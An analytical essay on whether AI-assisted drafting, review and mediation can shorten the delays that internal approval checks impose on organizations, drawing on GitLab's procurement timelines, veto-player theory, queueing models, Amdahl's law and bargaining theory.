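# Whether AI-assisted coordination could cut the speed cost of internal checks

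## Internal checks and the time they take

Organizations of any size rarely let one person make an important decision alone. A company that wants to launch a product, buy a system or sign a contract usually needs approval from its lawyers, security staff and finance department, and any of them can delay it. An internal check is a step at which someone in the organization other than the proposer can stop or change a decision. Checks catch errors and self-dealing, but they take time. AI systems can now draft documents, summarise files, look for compromises and review other people's work, so an organization might hope to keep its checks and avoid most of the delay.

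Purchasing is an everyday example of where the delay comes from, and GitLab, which sells tools for software developers, publishes its purchasing timetable in a public handbook. Suppose a team there wants a new online service that will hold personal data, from a supplier GitLab has never used, at more than $25,000 a year. A buyer in the procurement team has two days to confirm that the contract and the amounts match. Finance staff check the budget and IT staff check the software, two days each. Then four steps run at the same time: legal review (up to 21 days for a new supplier, sometimes longer), price negotiation (12 days), security review (4 to 14 days) and privacy review (4 to 14 days). The buyer takes two more days for a last check, and GitLab allows four days for final approvals and signatures.

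GitLab's targets for a purchase add up to about 31 days if the numbered stages run one after another and the lawyers need three weeks. Ten of those days are for the steps before and after the parallel block. If the four parallel steps also ran one after another, the purchase would take up to 71 days.

The speed cost of a set of checks is the extra time a decision takes because of them. Here it is less than 31 days, because a buyer with no colleagues to ask would still have to negotiate the price and wait for the supplier to sign. Two or three weeks is a fairer guess. How much time a single check adds is harder to estimate, because it depends on what else is happening. If a 21-day legal review and a 14-day security review start together, abolishing the security review would save no time. But the supplier often needs one or two weeks to fill in the security questionnaire, and GitLab starts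 counting the 14 days only after that. If the questionnaire takes two weeks, the security review finishes a week after the legal review, and speeding up the legal review saves no time.

A veto point is an internal check that can block a decision on its own. GitLab's procurement team is a veto point for purchases above set thresholds, because GitLab approves no purchase order until that team has negotiated. A colleague who can only demand a rewrite or record an objection is a check but not a veto point. A unified rival is a competitor in which one person or group can decide without anyone else's consent, such as a small firm whose founder signs as soon as she accepts the price.

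### Veto players and vetocracy

Much of the theory of blocking power comes from the study of governments. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) defined a veto player as an individual or collective actor who must agree before the status quo can change. He argued that the potential for change falls as veto players become more numerous, further apart in their positions, and more united internally. Internal unity matters because a committee whose members all think alike has only one position to satisfy, while a divided committee can form majorities for a range of changes.

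Tsebelis's later book, *Veto Players* (2002), uses the winset, the set of outcomes that every veto player prefers to the status quo. In a made-up example, a company has 40 seats of some software. The head of sales wants 100, finance wants 60 and security wants 50, and each accepts any number closer to their ideal than 40 is. Sales would accept anything between 40 and 160, finance 40 to 80, and security 40 to 60, so any deal must be between 40 and 60.

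Adding a marketing department that would like 70 seats rules out nothing the others had left open, because it accepts anything from 40 to 100. Adding instead a privacy officer who would like 30 blocks any increase, because she accepts only numbers between 20 and 40. We can therefore learn little from the number of checks without knowing how far apart the checkers' preferences are. Tsebelis also pointed out that whoever makes the take-it-or-leave-it proposal has real power when the winset is large but almost none when it is small.

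The theory covers how far a decision can move from the status quo but does not predict how long it takes. The nearest evidence on timing comes from the European Union. Koenig and Schulz (1997) found that letting member governments decide by qualified majority shortened the time from proposal to decision, while involving the European Parliament lengthened it. These two factors had by far the largest effects of anything they measured. König (2007), who analysed all the European Commission's proposals from 1984 to 1999, also found that majority voting shortened decision times, and that Parliament's involvement caused a modest delay. Both studies cover lawmaking in a Union of at most fifteen states, so they support the direction of the effect inside a company but provide little evidence of its size.

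Francis Fukuyama, another political scientist, calls a system with too many blockers a vetocracy. *The Decay of American Political Institutions*, his 2013 essay in The American Interest, applies the term to the United States, where he argues that checks and balances make it extremely hard for an electoral majority to reach collective decisions. He later shortened the definition to "rule by veto" in Persuasion's *Vetocracy and the Undermining of American Global Power*. He mainly compares how Britain and the United States pass their budgets. British civil servants draw up the budget under instructions from the cabinet, and the House of Commons usually votes yes or no within a week or two of its presentation. The American budget spends months in committees, and members trade their support for concessions.

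Fukuyama's most striking case is the harbour at Oakland, California. The port started planning in the 1970s to dredge it for larger container ships, but a final plan emerged only in 1994. The Army's engineers, two federal agencies for wildlife and fisheries, the Environmental Protection Agency and their Californian counterparts all had to approve, and opponents challenged one plan after another for disposing of the dredged material in court. Fukuyama attributes the American delay to the number of parties who can stop a decision, made much worse by polarization, which fits Tsebelis's point about distance. He does not blame consultation itself, and writes that Sweden and Japan handle conflicts of this kind through quiet consultation with the bureaucracy.

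The two men differ on whether any of this is bad. Fukuyama wants stronger ways to force a decision. Tsebelis takes no side, since people who dislike the status quo will want a system that can change it quickly and people who like it will not. He also cites Witold Henisz, who found higher growth and investment where governments could not easily change the economic rules.

The analogy between states and firms calls for care because checks in a firm are easier to overrule and much easier to lose. The United States Senate has its veto over legislation under the constitution, and no superior can take it away, whereas a company's security team has its veto because the chief executive allows it.

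### Where the time goes

The delay at a check has five parts: preparing the file, waiting in the queue, examination, settling disagreements, and rework. GitLab's targets combine several of these, as most companies' figures do, but its handbook contains some evidence of each.

Preparation, which happens before any reviewer starts work, can take the longest, as the security questionnaire shows. Waiting is the time a complete file sits until someone is free. GitLab warns that urgent requests make it harder to meet its targets for requests that staff opened on time, as happens in a queue. In the model of *Queue & AI* (2026), every extra minute a reviewer spends on one item delays all the items behind it. Examination is the time spent reading the file. Disagreement shows up in the contract edits that GitLab's lawyers and the supplier's lawyers send back and forth, which GitLab says can last from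 a week to several months. Departments within one company also have these disagreements, with less paperwork.

Rework is the time a proposer spends changing a proposal and resubmitting it. GitLab's *Tips for Submitting a Zip Request*, a guide to its purchasing software, warns staff that an inaccurate account of what data a supplier will see delays the review. The best figures come from cancer centres in the United States, which must put clinical trials through an internal scientific review. *Institutional Scientific Review of Cancer Clinical Research Protocols* reports a median of 35 days when the committee approved at its first decision, 68 days at the second and 116 at the third. Weaker or more complicated trials presumably need more rounds, so the extra rounds may not account for the whole gap. Trials for which the committee requested no changes still took a median of 39 days, against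 73 for those with four or more requests, so more than half of the longer time would probably have remained even with a perfect proposal.

AI tools exist or are plausible for all five parts. These include auto-approval, in which software accepts an item without a human reading it. An AI mediator drafts statements or compromises for a group from its members' views. An AI delegate deliberates or negotiates on behalf of one person or unit.

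| Part of the delay | In the GitLab purchase | AI tools aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the file | Supplier fills in security and privacy forms | Assistants that draft answers and flag missing documents |
| Waiting in the queue | Request sits until a lawyer is free | Sorting by risk, auto-approval of routine items |
| Examination | Lawyers read the contract, security staff read audit reports | Summaries, AI reviewers that mark doubtful passages |
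| Settling disagreement | Lawyers exchange contract edits | AI mediators, AI delegates |
| Rework | Requester corrects the request and resubmits it | Tools that test a draft against the reviewers' criteria beforehand |

Some of this predates current AI systems. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes a team of launch engineers who audit new products, sign off on those they judge safe, and work with the owners of slow approvals to approve common cases automatically. Sebastian Kirsch's *Reliable Launches at Scale* (2017) reports that Google later turned the launch checklist into a self-service tool. Language models add the ability to handle files that do not fit a form, such as a contract with unusual terms or an objection in an email.

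How well AI models handle internal checks inside a real organization is mostly unmeasured. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) separates the technical difficulty of a task from the difficulty that comes from scattered information, other people's approvals and conflicting interests. Its example is a human resources employee who has to fix staff service dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the answer depends on a handbook, a merger agreement, a benefits administrator and other sources that may contradict each other. The paper examined 522 prominent AI benchmarks, and only 118 claimed to cover any of these organizational conditions. High scores on law or coding tests are therefore weak evidence that a model would shorten GitLab's 31 days, most of which are spent dealing with those conditions.

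### The argument from competition

Internal checks make an organization slower, and some of its rivals may have none. The worry is that where moving first is an advantage, the organization with checks loses customers or ground to those rivals, and then either accepts the loss or drops its checks. Few leading organizations would end up with checks, even if everybody would have preferred that all of them keep theirs. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the companies at the frontier of AI as able to slow their own pace but not each other's.

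The argument holds only if speed brings a real advantage, which it often does not, and if the checks take up a good share of the total time. GitLab does not accept "Supplier wants it signed today" as a reason to hurry a purchase. It asks for a specific, quantified loss, which suggests that a delay of a few weeks usually does it little harm. If a product takes eleven months to build and one month to review, a rival without any review gains only that month. But if AI tools cut the building time to one month and leave the review time unchanged, review becomes half of the total and the rival is twice as fast. This seems to me the strongest reason to take the argument more seriously now than ten years ago, and it holds even if no check has become slower.

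Checks also save some time. Google's launch team wants every question on its checklist to be justified, ideally by a past launch that went wrong, and a rival that skips the question may have the same failure. The delay that checks cause varies enormously. Some firms consult widely and still decide fast. Google has put up to 70 launches through its process in a week, though that figure doesn't show how long each one waited. *Phase III Clinical Trial Development* found that opening a large cancer trial took 769 steps, 36 approvals and a median of about two and a half years, with the approvals spread over several institutions. At one of the cancer centres in that study, opening a trial took anywhere from 21 to 836 days.

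A check can lapse without anyone deciding to drop it. Google reports that engineers tend to bypass processes they find too burdensome, especially under deadline pressure. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) argues that the influence of ethics staff at AI companies depends on whether they keep the authority to affect decisions once competitors speed up. They can lose that authority even if the organization chart stays the same.

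### Two questions

Can AI remove the delay, and does the check still work afterwards? A check works if it would catch and stop a bad proposal, and it is a formality if it still exists in the rules but would no longer do so. Formalities are much older than AI. Fukuyama thinks the public consultations that American agencies have had to hold since 1946 have become largely pro forma, with the real decisions made in fights between organized interests.

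A shorter review time doesn't show that the review still works, because the easiest way to shorten a review is to skip it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company whose review times recovered this way, as more and more code bypassed substantive human review. Review can also weaken while a manager still signs off. AI eases the limits on a manager's attention, as *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out, but a system that keeps delivering finished proposals with plausible reasons moves from supporting the manager's judgement to replacing it.

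AI assistance could also make checks better. In the *Queue & AI* model, reviewers look harder at each item when their time is less scarce, so a tool that took the easy files off a lawyer's desk could let her check the difficult ones better and faster. Telling whether checks have become better or worse requires a measure besides time. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose counting how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, and they treat a power to stop that nobody has ever used or tested as a claim, "not a fact".

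## How much waiting AI could remove

Suppose two firms want to launch the same new software feature. The numbers here are illustrative. The first firm builds the feature in 20 days. Its legal, security and finance teams then check it one after another, taking 5 days each, and the departments need another 5 days to settle a dispute about it, so the firm launches after 40 days. The second firm is unified. It also builds the feature in 20 days but has a single 5-day check, so it launches after 25.

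Now both firms buy AI coding tools and build in 5 days. The checked firm launches after 25 days and the rival after 10. The gap is still 15 days because the tools didn't shorten the checks, but the checked firm now takes 2.5 times as long as its rival, up from 1.6. The table adds further improvements one at a time, and each row includes the changes above it.

| Change | Checked firm (days) | Unified rival (days) | Gap (days) | Ratio |
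|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 | 25 | 15 | 1.6 |
| AI cuts building to 5 days | 25 | 10 | 15 | 2.5 |
| AI cuts each check to 1 day | 13 | 6 | 7 | 2.2 |
| AI cuts the dispute to 1 day | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| The three checks run in parallel | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1.2 |

AI cuts the checked firm's time to launch from 40 days to 7, but it also cuts the rival's from 25 to 6. The competition depends on the remaining gap of one day. While the checks run in series, the gap equals the length of two checks plus the dispute, and building time cancels out. If only the checked firm had quick checks, it would launch after 7 days and the rival after 10, but it would keep that lead only until the rival bought the same tools.

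The easiest saving in the example needs no AI. If the firm had run its three checks in parallel from the start, it would have launched after 30 days, cutting the gap from 15 days to 5. GitLab already runs its four steps in parallel, so AI has less waiting to remove at a company like GitLab. If the parallel checks take as long as the rival's one check, the dispute accounts for the whole remaining gap. The dispute is also the least certain entry in the table, since disputes between departments may last for reasons that better drafting doesn't address.

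Checks can make up for a one-day delay by preventing failed launches. Suppose a failed launch means starting again, and the checked firm's extra scrutiny prevents one failure in every six launches. The rival's average then rises from 6 days to 7, the same as the checked firm's. When the checked firm took 25 days and the rival 10, the checks could not close the gap, because the rival could have failed every first attempt, started over and still launched 5 days earlier.

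### Amdahl's law

The same coding tool made the rival 2.5 times as fast and the checked firm only 1.6 times as fast. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, gave the general rule for computers in 1967. If a step takes a fraction f of the total time, and a tool makes that step s times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. Building was half of the checked firm's 40 days, so a fourfold speedup gives 1 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 1.6. For the rival, building was 80% of 25 days, which gives 1 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 2.5. Even if building took no time, the checked firm would become only twice as fast and the rival five times as fast.

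*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) makes the same calculation for chip design. If engineers spend 20% of their time writing the design and a tool makes the writing 20 times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.235 times as fast. An infinitely fast tool would make it 1.25 times as fast. The paper uses this to warn against extrapolating from one step, and adds that real work does not run strictly in sequence. Overlapping the steps can save time even when nobody does less work. A faster tool can also save no time, if the draft would have been ready before a fixed review date without it. For example, if a committee meets on day 30, writing the file in 5 days instead of 20 does not lead to an earlier decision.

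AI companies have met this limit themselves. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human code review became a new bottleneck. The company thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity. Outside engineering, its staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than it can pursue. This is a self-report, though hardly a flattering one, and the pattern is what Amdahl's law would predict.

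Amdahl's law pessimistically assumes a fixed amount of work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which assumes that extra AI agents cannot speed up the unfamiliar part of a task, contrasts this law with a rule by John Gustafson (1988). Gustafson's rule reflects that people with faster tools often take on more work in the same time. Taking on more work helps a firm whose output is limited by building. But a firm with checks sends the extra work to its reviewers, so the 5-day check in the example may take longer.

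### Queues

The simplest model of a review queue has one reviewer who takes items in order of arrival. Items arrive at random moments and some take longer to examine than others. The average time from an item's arrival to the decision is then

1 / (capacity − arrivals),

with both measured in items per week. Suppose the reviewer can handle 10 items a week. If 8 arrive, an item takes half a week on average, or two and a half working days. The examination accounts for half a day of that and waiting for the other two. If 9.5 arrive, an item takes two weeks, and the examination is still half a day. The number of items rose by 19% and the time quadrupled.

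This happens because the time to clear a backlog depends on the reviewer's spare capacity. A reviewer with a free day each week can clear a backlog from Monday by Thursday. One with two free hours a week takes a long time to catch up, and more items arrive in the meantime.

Faster drafting can therefore make the whole process slower. If a proposal takes a week to draft, and reviewers who can handle 10 a week receive 8, review takes half a week and the total is a week and a half. If AI halves the drafting time and staff use some of the time they save to send 9.5 proposals a week, review takes two weeks and the total rises to two and a half. If staff doubled their output to 16 a week, review time would have no stable average, because the backlog would grow by 6 proposals every week until someone intervened. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* followed a company where the queue for substantive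 review never returned to its earlier speed.

Adding review capacity shortens reviews just as sharply. If AI assistance doubles the reviewer's capacity from 10 to 20 items a week and 9.5 still arrive, the average time falls from ten working days to about half a day, a factor of 21. With 8 arrivals a week, the same doubling makes review six times as fast. If arrivals also double, from 9.5 to 19, an item takes one week on average, half as long as before. A review tool therefore saves the most time where the queue is worst, provided that arrivals don't grow to match.

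An organization can also limit how much work enters review. *The Final Bottleneck*, a software developer's blog post from February 2026, recommends this when one part of a pipeline becomes much faster than the rest. Its example is Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests (proposed code changes) from people its maintainers do not trust yet. Inside a company, the equivalent would be a cap on how many proposals each team may have in review at once. This would keep the check intact but give up some of the speed that AI drafting offered.

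The formula assumes that the reviewer eventually examines everything. Where deadlines are fixed, some items will go through unexamined. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) gives a numerical example. If software can fully check 20% of the work and the human reviewers have time for half of the rest, 60% gets a check. When the volume doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, the share falls to 40%. It would stay at 100% if software could do all the checking. So the same overload can delay work in one organization and leave work unchecked in another, and measuring review time will capture only the delay.

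### Checks in parallel

Running checks in parallel shortens the total wait, but the gains are limited. Roy Radner's 1993 model of the firm, which *Avalon-M1* (2026) summarises, treats managers as processors that combine information. Adding processors in parallel reduces delay, but with diminishing returns, because some of them have to combine the partial results. Similarly, when three checks run in parallel, someone has to reconcile the verdicts. If the lawyers demand a change to the product after the security team has approved it, security may have to review it again.

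Parallel checks also use more reviewing time. Suppose each of three teams rejects 20% of what it sees. In series, the second team never sees what the first rejected, so an average proposal takes 2.44 checks. In parallel it takes 3, which is 23% more. That hardly matters when the teams have time to spare. But if 9.5 proposals arrive each week and each team can handle 10, the second team in a series receives only 7.6 and the third about 6.1. A proposal that passes all three checks spends an average of two weeks at the first and about 0.7 weeks at the other two combined, or 2.7 weeks in total. In parallel, every team receives 9.5 proposals and takes two weeks on average. Each proposal has to wait for the slowest team, so the average total is more than two weeks. Running the checks in parallel therefore saves at most a quarter of the time and may save nothing.

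*A Hybrid Agent-Based and System Dynamics Framework for Modelling Project Execution* (2025) found a trade-off of this kind in simulated research projects. Running tasks in parallel instead of in strict sequence raised the on-time rate from 67% to 100%, but it also raised the average cycle time from 25 weeks to 48. The simulated tasks are project work, so these results are only a rough guide to approvals.

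The timing of the checks is separate from the rule for combining them, so three reviewers who each have a veto block as much whether they work at the same time or in turn. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) compares hierarchies, in which every reviewer must approve, with polyarchies, in which one approval is enough. Hierarchies stop more bad proposals and also more good ones.

Suppose each reviewer catches 70% of bad proposals and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. If all three must approve, 2.7% of bad proposals and 73% of good ones get through. If any two approvals are enough, 22% of bad proposals and 97% of good ones get through. If any one is enough, 66% of bad proposals and nearly all good ones get through. These figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, which is optimistic for colleagues who read the same file and more so for copies of one AI model. A company that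 switches to requiring any one approval speeds up by checking less, so the time saved is not due to AI.

### Errors that come back as rework

In the simple queue, an item is finished once someone has examined it. Silvia Bartolucci and Pierpaolo Vivo dropped that assumption in *Queue & AI: When Faster Tasks Slow Down the Workflow* (May 2026). They model one team with a fixed amount of attention and items that arrive at random. The team can do an item by hand, which takes a fairly predictable time, or have an AI system draft it, which takes almost no human time, and have a reviewer check the draft. A longer review lowers the chance that an error gets through, but each extra hour lowers it by less than the one before, and some errors may survive any amount of review. An error that gets through comes back to the same team later, perhaps as a complaint or an audit finding.

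The team has to review each AI-drafted item and sometimes do a lot of rework. In the paper's main example, which uses made-up numbers, an item takes about an hour by hand. Reviewing an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts need rework, which takes another 2.3 hours on average. The average time per item is then 51 minutes, 15% less than by hand.

The queue can still get longer, because waiting time depends on how much the items vary as well as on their average. The standard formula for the mean wait before the team starts on an item is

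W = λ · E[T²] / (2C · (C − λ · E[T])),

where λ is the number of arrivals per hour, T the attention an item takes, E the average and C the hours of attention the team supplies per hour. The formula squares T, so long items count for far more than short ones. A single three-hour item contributes 9 to the sum of squares, and three one-hour items contribute 3.

With the paper's numbers, if one item arrives every two hours, the mean wait is 33 minutes when the team works by hand and 42 minutes when it uses AI. The waits are equal at about 0.76 items per hour. Above that rate, the team working by hand is so close to capacity that AI's lower average time per item matters more than its greater variation. At 0.9 items per hour, the mean wait is about 5 hours by hand and 3.1 hours with AI.

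These waits leave out the time the team spends on the item itself, which is 9 minutes shorter with AI. With that time included, both routes take about 93 minutes when one item arrives every two hours, and the AI route is never slower by much more than a minute at any load. The AI route could be much slower if AI saved less time. If AI-drafted items took 57 minutes on average, with the same relative variation, an item would take 2.4 hours in total at 0.6 arrivals per hour, compared with 1.8 hours by hand. The warning in *Queue & AI* is therefore strongest where AI saves little time and the team isn't yet overloaded.

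AI can help an overloaded team a great deal. Suppose 1.1 items arrive per hour and each takes an hour by hand, so the backlog grows without limit. With the AI figures above, the team keeps up if it sends at least 61% of items through the AI route. At 1.2 items per hour, it would fall behind even if it sent every item that way. AI saves time only if review plus expected rework takes less time than doing the item by hand. Drafting speed doesn't affect this because the model assumes drafting takes no time.

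Overload also changes which drafts people review. In the model, a reviewer reads a draft only if the risk of an error exceeds a threshold, which is the cost of the reviewer's time divided by the product of the review's effectiveness and the loss from a missed error. A longer queue makes the reviewer's time more costly, which raises the threshold. In one of the paper's examples, riskier drafts become more common and the threshold rises from 11% to 33%. A draft with a 25% chance of containing an error would then go through unread, and letting it through would be sensible given the queue.

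The model leaves out a lot, and the omissions bias its results in different directions. It holds the number of arrivals fixed, so it leaves out the many extra proposals that faster drafting can cause, and it assumes that arrivals don't come in bursts, though they do before deadlines. Both assumptions make the AI route look better than it may be. The model also holds the AI system's error rate fixed and assumes that longer review doesn't reduce the severity of the errors that escape, which probably makes AI look worse.

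Errors in the model are accidental, whereas a proposer who learns which files get little scrutiny can make the next one resemble them. The model also includes only one team, so it leaves out successive veto points and disputes between them. Bartolucci and Vivo also warn that if customers or another department bear the consequences of mistakes, the team's records will make the AI route look more efficient than it is.

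There is some evidence that AI output has this shape, with many items that are quick to handle and a few that take very long. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) analysed 33,707 pull requests written by AI coding agents. Maintainers merged 28.3% of them instantly, while others needed rounds of feedback that the agents often abandoned. The study measured effort spent on the pull request itself, not how many errors escaped and came back. The high-effort pull requests were fairly easy to identify in advance from features such as file types and size. Reviewers who looked at only the 20% with the highest predicted effort would have caught 69% of them. A team could use such predictions to separate the slow items from the quick ones. The model doesn't allow for this because it treats all items as alike beforehand.

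### When a gap matters

How much a 15-day delay matters depends on the competition, and it could matter among leading AI models. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's index of model capabilities for about a year. After another model overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. A company that launches 15 days late would lose nearly a third of a seven-week lead, compared with 2% for a one-day delay. The commercial loss may be smaller, because leading an index is not the same as winning customers.

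The calculation changes for an investment that should last ten years, such as a factory. If the project earns 10% a year, a 15-day delay costs about 0.4% of its value. A check that takes 15 days would pay for itself if it stopped one ruinous project in about 240. This too is an illustration, but the figures would have to be wrong by a large factor before the delay mattered more than the quality of the decision.

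Even in a race, the value of a small lead is uncertain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies competing for a commercial prize. Only differences between their arrival dates affect who wins, so delaying all three by a year changes nobody's chances. With the paper's numbers, arriving a month before both rivals raises a company's chance of winning from 33% to about 35%. In the model, this small gain is enough, when each company also bears only part of the danger it creates, to make them complete a stretch of development in 18 months that would take 69 months under a common rule. Gan chose the sensitivity to arrival dates to make the model reproduce an assumed speed of racing, so the model doesn't measure how much a month's lead is worth.

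Moving later is sometimes better. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026) lists economic models in which the second mover has the advantage, starting with Jennifer Reinganum's 1985 model of research and development. It also cites a 2017 model in which researchers gain by letting an idea mature but risk a rival publishing first. A firm delayed by its checks may lose nothing if a competitor discovers what customers dislike in the meantime.

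Small gaps add up when a firm repeats the same kind of decision and can't start one round until the last has finished. The ratio between two firms' round lengths then matters more than the difference in days. In the two-firm example, when AI shortens only building, the rival completes 36 launches a year and the checked firm 14, and each launch gives a firm information about customers that the other doesn't have. With quick parallel checks and a one-day dispute, the rival completes 60 and the checked firm 52.

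## Delay caused by disagreement

A reviewer who has read the whole file may still refuse to sign for weeks because a concession would be worth more to her department than the time it loses. Faster reading and drafting don't shorten this delay. In the two-firm example, a dispute between departments kept the checked firm behind its rival even after the checks became quick. Economists have long studied why people take so long to make a deal that would benefit them all, and their models help distinguish the delay that an AI mediator or delegate could remove from the delay it couldn't.

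Suppose two departments of one company, sales and customer support, both need a new customer database. It costs $100,000, and the company will buy it only if the two department heads agree on how to split the price. The database is worth $80,000 to each department, so buying it would give them a combined gain of $60,000. Any split in which each pays between $20,000 and $80,000 leaves neither worse off, so they only have to pick one.

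### Bargaining with nothing hidden

Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model of this situation in 1982. Two sides take turns making offers, with no limit on the number of rounds, and every round of delay shrinks what each would get. Both reason perfectly, and each knows everything about the other, including how much the other loses by waiting. Suppose sales and support exchange one offer a week and each week costs them 5% of their gain. The side that makes the first offer then gets this share of the total gain:

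1 / (1 + 0.95) = 51.3%.

Sales therefore offers to pay $49,231, leaving support to pay $50,769. Support could refuse and make the same kind of offer a week later, for a gain of $30,769, but the 5% loss would reduce that to $29,231. The first offer already gives support that much, so it has no reason to refuse and the two settle at once. Impatience changes how they split the cost but not when they agree. If support lost 10% a week and sales still lost 5%, support would pay $61,379 and still agree on the first day.

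In the model, the two heads' interests conflict completely over the price, since every dollar one saves comes out of the other's budget. There is still no delay, so conflict of interest alone is not enough to explain a long dispute.

The model leaves out the work of finding possible deals. The departments also have to settle when the database goes live, who trains the staff and which old records to move. With ten such terms and three options for each, there are 59,049 possible packages. People who settle the terms one at a time can miss a package in which support accepts a later start and sales pays for the training. An AI mediator could compare every package with what each side has said it wants, and give both department heads several complete drafts on the same afternoon. AI should save the most time in this part of a dispute, as long as each side has told the truth about what it wants.

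### What each side hides

Suppose the old system costs support either $2,000 or $1,000 a week in wasted staff time, and only support knows which. Sales would let support pay $40,000 instead of $60,000 if it believed the lower figure. But support could say the database hardly matters whichever figure is true, so sales has no reason to believe it.

A department that holds out for ten weeks pays $40,000 instead of $60,000. If it loses $2,000 a week while it waits, the delay uses up the whole $20,000 saving, so it may as well pay $60,000 now. If it loses $1,000 a week, it comes out $10,000 ahead by waiting. Ten weeks of refusal therefore convince sales that support has less at stake, because a department with more at stake would gain nothing by refusing. The delay happens because support has no cheaper way to prove its claim, not because anyone is slow or stubborn.

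A neutral AI system might settle the dispute between sales and support over the weekly loss. If support gave it confidential access to time sheets and customer requests, the system could work out the loss in an afternoon and tell sales only which of the two figures was right. This would remove the ten-week delay without showing sales any of the records. It would only work if the records were relevant and support could not doctor them. If the system only interviewed the head of support, confidentiality might make her more willing to talk, but she could still give it the lower figure, as she does to sales.

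### Waiting for the other side to give in

Alesina and Drazen (1991), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, asked why governments run deficits for years when everyone agrees that taxes must eventually rise. In their model, two groups each hope that the other will bear most of the tax increase. The group that gives in pays a fixed share, more than half, and the other pays the rest. The groups do not bargain over this share. Meanwhile both suffer from inflation and other stopgap ways of financing the state, and neither knows how badly the other is suffering. Each group holds out until the cost of waiting a little longer equals

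(chance that the other side gives in during that time) × (what it saves if the other side does).

Economists call this kind of delay a war of attrition. It occurs only if the groups differ in how much waiting hurts them and each is unsure how much it hurts the other. If everyone knew which group suffered more, that group would give in immediately, since it would have no hope of outlasting the other.

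In a simplified version for the two departments, the department whose head gives in first pays $70,000 and the other pays $30,000, a difference of $40,000. Each department loses between $1,000 and $4,000 a week under the old system, with every amount equally likely, and only that department knows the figure. A department that loses $4,000 a week gives in at once, while one that loses $2,500 is prepared to hold out for almost nine weeks. On average the dispute lasts about seven weeks. If the split were 60/40, the dispute would last half as long on average, and with equal shares there would be no delay because neither department would gain by holding out. Alesina and Drazen also found that equal shares bring immediate agreement and that more unequal shares bring longer delays.

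AI could prolong a dispute by reducing the losses from waiting. If the departments get an assistant that copies records between their old systems and halves the weekly losses of both, the dispute lasts 14 weeks on average instead of seven, and the company loses as much money in total as before. Alesina and Drazen have a similar result for whole economies, where arrangements that soften the effects of inflation, such as indexation, postpone the settlement. They also mention the cost of lobbying to keep the burden off one's own group. An AI delegate meant to help settle the dispute would lower that cost too by writing the objections and sitting through the meetings, and so could prolong the dispute.

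Better drafts would not help much either, because in a war of attrition the terms are often known from the start. In 1922 the French finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20% across the board. Conservatives and Socialists both opposed it, and nothing was done for eighteen months while inflation rose sharply. Raymond Poincaré's programme, which finally stabilized French finances in 1926, closely resembled one he had proposed in 1924. Israel's government had also rejected many parts of its successful 1985 programme when they were proposed earlier. By contrast, Britain stabilized quickly after the First World War because the Conservatives were dominant. These cases led the two economists to their model, so they illustrate it but do not test it.

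An AI mediator could end the wait if it could verify both departments' losses and announce whose were larger. The department with the larger losses would then pay $70,000. Before a dispute starts, when neither head knows which department that will be, both should want mediation, because each expects to pay $50,000 on average with or without it and mediation would avoid the wait. Once the dispute starts, a head who suspects that her losses are larger has good reason to refuse mediation. A company that wants to avoid the wait should therefore commit its departments to mediation in advance.

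### Why no mediator can find every good deal

Even a perfect mediator can fail to secure a deal that would benefit both sides. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves this for one buyer and one seller, each of whom knows privately what an object is worth to them. The two values are independent, and their possible ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile. If both sides take part voluntarily, both may lie when it benefits them, and nobody outside puts in money, then no procedure can guarantee a trade whenever the object is worth more to the buyer than to the seller.

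The two departments fit this description if we think of sales as buying support's consent by paying enough of the price. Suppose the database is worth between $0 and $100,000 to each department, with every amount equally likely. The company should buy it whenever the two values add up to more than its price of $100,000. A mediator asks each department head for a sealed contribution, buys the database if the sum covers the price, and splits any excess equally between them. Each head has a reason to offer less than the database is worth to her. If each makes her best offer given how the other chooses hers, a department that values the database at $25,000 or more offers two-thirds of its value plus $8,333.

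Two departments that each value the database at $60,000 would then offer $48,333 each. Their offers total $3,333 less than the price, so the company doesn't buy a database worth $20,000 more than it costs. Over all possible values, the company misses 44% of the worthwhile purchases, but these are the ones with the smallest gains, so it loses only 16% of the total gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better in this case. That includes weeks of offers and counteroffers, where the loss can take the form of delay, and any AI mediator that relies on what the parties tell it.

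A mediator can avoid the theorem's result only where one of its assumptions fails, and some of them do fail inside a company. For example, the head office can put in money. Each department could pay only the part of the price that the other's stated value doesn't cover, with the head office paying the rest. If each valued the database at $60,000, each would pay $40,000 and the head office would pay $20,000. A department's own statement would then affect whether the company buys but not what the department pays, so it would do best by telling the truth. The head office would cover a third of the price on average, though the money never leaves the company. But if both department heads agreed to claim $100,000, neither department would pay anything, and the head office would buy a database that might be nearly useless to both.

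Two people who dislike risk may also do better than the theorem suggests. *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, by Garratt and Pycia, shows that the theorem's result depends on people valuing an extra dollar equally whatever else they have. With enough risk aversion, fully efficient trade becomes possible. It is doubtful that this helps much when a department head is spending the company's money. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* also cites work showing that efficiency returns as the number of buyers and sellers grows, but a trade between two departments of one firm rarely involves many of either.

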